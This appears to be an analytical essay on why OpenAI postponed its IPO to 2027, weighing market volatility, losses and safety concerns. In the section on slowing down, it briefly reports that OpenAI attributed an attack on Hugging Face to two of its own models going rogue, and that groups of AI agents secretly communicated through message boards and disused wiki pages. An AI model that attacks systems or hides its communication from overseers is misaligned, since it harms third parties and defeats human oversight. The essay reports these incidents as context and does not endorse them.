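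According to Quartz (2026), the advisers were worried about SpaceX's falling share price and volatile technology stocks, and doubted that small investors would buy OpenAI shares at the valuation it wanted. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) reported that Bloomberg also gave volatility as the reason. Morningstar, citing the Times, gave OpenAI's growing losses as another reason. Neither Quartz nor Techzine mentions safety as a reason for the delay, although Techzine's article also discusses the government's security concerns about GPT-5.6.

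OpenAI had hired its banks and completed its filing, but that does not establish PitchBook's conclusion that price was the only open question and readiness was never the constraint. SEC staff usually take about four weeks to send their first comments. If OpenAI filed on 8 June, the date PitchBook gives, it would not normally have received any by 25 June, and even a filing in late May would have left it little time to answer them. A completed draft is also weak evidence that a company can produce reliable accounts every quarter, which was part of Friar's concern.

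SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on 26 June. Shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also slipped, Dina reported, presumably because a later listing would mean later fees. SoftBank owns stakes in hundreds of companies that have no market price. The strategist Hiroki Takei said that listing OpenAI would give investors a benchmark for one of the largest of these stakes, according to Quartz. Lenders had also cited the lack of a market price when SoftBank tried to borrow against its OpenAI shares earlier that month. SoftBank's shareholders could therefore lose from a delay even if they thought OpenAI was worth as much as before.

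Technology shares in general also fell that day, which Quartz linked to Apple's price increases on some MacBooks and iPads and to worries about the cost of AI infrastructure. The market reaction shows that investors had been counting on an early listing, but it isn't evidence of why OpenAI was reconsidering.

### From "or sooner" to "not 2026"

At an all-hands meeting on 19 August, Friar called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" and said the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility over timing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). She also told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first.

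Friar made growth the condition for an earlier listing, even though OpenAI had announced only the day before that it had paused some training for safety reasons. Growth was an odd condition to choose if safety was already delaying the listing in August.

On 8 September, Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference that revenue from business customers had risen 32% from June to July and annualised revenue had risen 20%, Estrada reported. The condition for listing sooner seemed close to being met, but three days later Altman ruled out listing in 2026.

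Public alarm about AI had grown sharply that week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His posts received more than 150 million views, according to 金融界's *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies had already signed a petition in late July asking for a way to slow development.

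Altman told Fortune on 11 September that this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety. Ma reported him as saying that OpenAI would list when the business was ready and when the company was ready for "what the moment is like in society with this technology". He also said OpenAI had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of capability, so that safety work could catch up.

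He was giving up a realistic chance to list in 2026. OpenAI's draft had been with the SEC for about three months, and a company can begin trading about four weeks after it files publicly. Anthropic listed in November.

### What slowing down cost OpenAI

Giving up sales or research time for safety is better evidence of a company's priorities than only talking about doing so. OpenAI gave up sales or research time in some cases and only talked about it in others.

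On 21 July, OpenAI said that two of its most capable models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Ma reported that further incidents had occurred by September, including some in which groups of AI agents secretly communicated through message boards and disused wiki pages.

In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the attack. The pause covered some of the training for Astra, its next major model. OpenAI wrote that it used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It kept larger reinforcement learning runs paused for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

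OpenAI also slowed development of Astra itself after finding that the model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Its safety policy required better safeguards before development continued at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, so this was unlike the government's request over GPT-5.6.

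A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on 1 September that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI would first give it to a small group that included the US government and companies in a cybersecurity programme. The delay was short, since by 10 September OpenAI had launched an Astra-based version of ChatGPT for financial firms.

OpenAI has not said how much the delay cost. If GPT-5.6 brought in all of the third quarter's extra revenue, it earned $39 million a day. At that rate, a three-week delay to Astra would have cost about $820 million in sales, or 8% of the quarter's revenue. The true figure is probably lower, because some customers would have kept paying for GPT-5.6 in the meantime. OpenAI also risked losing ground to Anthropic, which had just insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety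 standoff* (2026).

These setbacks slowed the growth that Friar said could bring the listing forward. But OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, so a weaker quarter mattered less than it would have a month before an IPO. If it had been determined to list as soon as possible, it would have had a strong reason to rush Astra's release.

Altman's talk of a wider slowdown required OpenAI to give up much less. He told staff in September that OpenAI might change its pace of development, perhaps together with other companies, though some might refuse. Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had common safety standards, 金融界 reported. On 14 September, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman expected the shift towards safety to require sacrifices and thought them worthwhile. OpenAI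 would make most of those sacrifices only if it slowed down further.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

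Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so an agreement might forbid companies from training a model below a certain perplexity until they had shown that it was safe.

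Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He said a limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became much more powerful.

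OpenAI gave up nothing by making the proposal, and an agreement would restrict its competitors too. If companies adopted strict limits, OpenAI could have to give up a lot, because its models are among the most capable. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its own pretraining by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else to agree, which is stronger evidence of willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

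### Weak finances and a nervous market

If OpenAI postponed the listing because it could not get the price it wanted, the change of plan should have followed bad news about the market or its business, and the new date should depend on growth. The record fits both predictions. On 8 June, Altman still expected to list within a year, and the banks were reportedly working towards an autumn listing. SpaceX's shares then soared and lost about a third of their peak value before Altman told staff about the move to 2027 on 24 June. In August, Friar said that strong growth could bring the date forward.

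The timing of OpenAI's accounts gave it another reason to wait. In a prospectus in autumn 2026, the latest full year would have been 2025. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year and took in $13.07 billion, according to Quartz, an operating loss of about $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the loss was about $1.35 per dollar, including the cost of staff shares. A 2027 prospectus would still show 2025, but alongside more recent and probably better results.

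This explanation also accounts for why OpenAI would not wait much longer. According to PitchBook, OpenAI projects that it will burn about $27 billion in cash in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027, or $90 billion in total, before capital spending and other investment. The March round provides $87 billion without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, and the autumn round added at least $11 billion. OpenAI could afford not to list in 2026, but it would probably need a lot more money by the end of 2027.

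A nervous market explains the delay less well in the autumn than in June. Anthropic's IPO in November showed that investors were willing to buy shares in a very large AI company, so after that the obstacle was more likely OpenAI's own price than the market as a whole.

The September interview, in which Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, fits the price explanation less well. Revenue was growing quickly, and OpenAI was asking private investors for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, well above the $1 trillion Altman had insisted on in June. If price was the only obstacle, a company that believed it could get $1.4 trillion should have been keen to list. OpenAI may have doubted its asking price, but investors did not force it to cut that price until October, after the interview.

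PitchBook said in July that two events would count against its view that price drove the delay: a listing in 2026, or a public S-1 with results strong enough to justify a $1 trillion valuation. Neither had happened by early December. This supports PitchBook's view only modestly, because almost any explanation for a delay predicts that OpenAI would not list in 2026, and nobody can judge an S-1 that is still confidential.

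### Safety

The safety incidents that Altman had in mind in September can't have caused the delay, because OpenAI was already close to deciding on it in June. The Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. OpenAI's own security team linked suspicious activity to the test only on 27 June, and the company took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack nearly a month after the Times report.

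Safety concerns probably helped turn a preference for 2027 into a definite decision, though they did not create the preference. In August, Friar left open a listing before 2027. By 11 September, Altman had ruled that out, although growth was strong and there was still time to list. The main new developments in between were about safety, including the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation.

Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called the safety fears valid but wondered whether "apocalyptic fears of the future" were easier to discuss than present concerns. The suspicion is reasonable, since safety is a more flattering reason for a delay than a disappointing price. But OpenAI had paused training and delayed a model before Altman gave the interview, so he did not invent the concern to explain the later listing.

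His phrase "ill-advised moment" could mean that OpenAI needed time to make its models safer, or that it was a bad time to sell shares because the public was frightened of AI. The safety reason suggests waiting for technical progress or an agreement between companies, while the commercial one suggests waiting until the fear fades or investors stop caring about it. Anthropic's share sale two months later showed that many investors were willing to buy despite the fear.

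The listing date reported in December is hard to reconcile with safety being the main condition. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI, asking for an agreement that did not yet exist. A report the next day still gave the first half of 2027 as the expected time for a listing, and EconoTimes discussed the listing alongside fundraising. OpenAI may expect to reach an agreement within months, or it may be willing to list without one.

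### Freedom to act during fast progress

Altman said in his June message that OpenAI might want to stay private if AI began to improve itself quickly. He wrote this 17 days before the Times report, so this explanation fits the timing of the move better than the safety explanation does. But Friar had first favoured 2027 months earlier, and OpenAI was reportedly still preparing for an autumn listing when Altman wrote the message. Investors' mood changed visibly over those 17 days, but no published evidence shows a change in OpenAI's view of self-improving AI.

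This explanation also implies that OpenAI would delay the listing further as AI research sped up. OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September, and METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Brockman still expected OpenAI to be ready in 2027, and the December report put the listing in the first half of that year. Either OpenAI did not think a takeoff was close enough to change its plans, or its need for money mattered more.

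In the September interview, Altman connected freedom to safety, telling Fortune that OpenAI had "put up with this incredibly complicated structure" because it needed to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business or shareholders. This is a good argument for keeping the nonprofit in control, but a weaker one for staying private, since the Foundation would still choose the whole board after a listing. If OpenAI delayed the IPO, directors and employees would not have a daily share price to worry about, which might make an expensive pause easier to order. But that advantage would last only until OpenAI listed, and Altman did not explain why it would need the freedom less in 2027 than in 2026.
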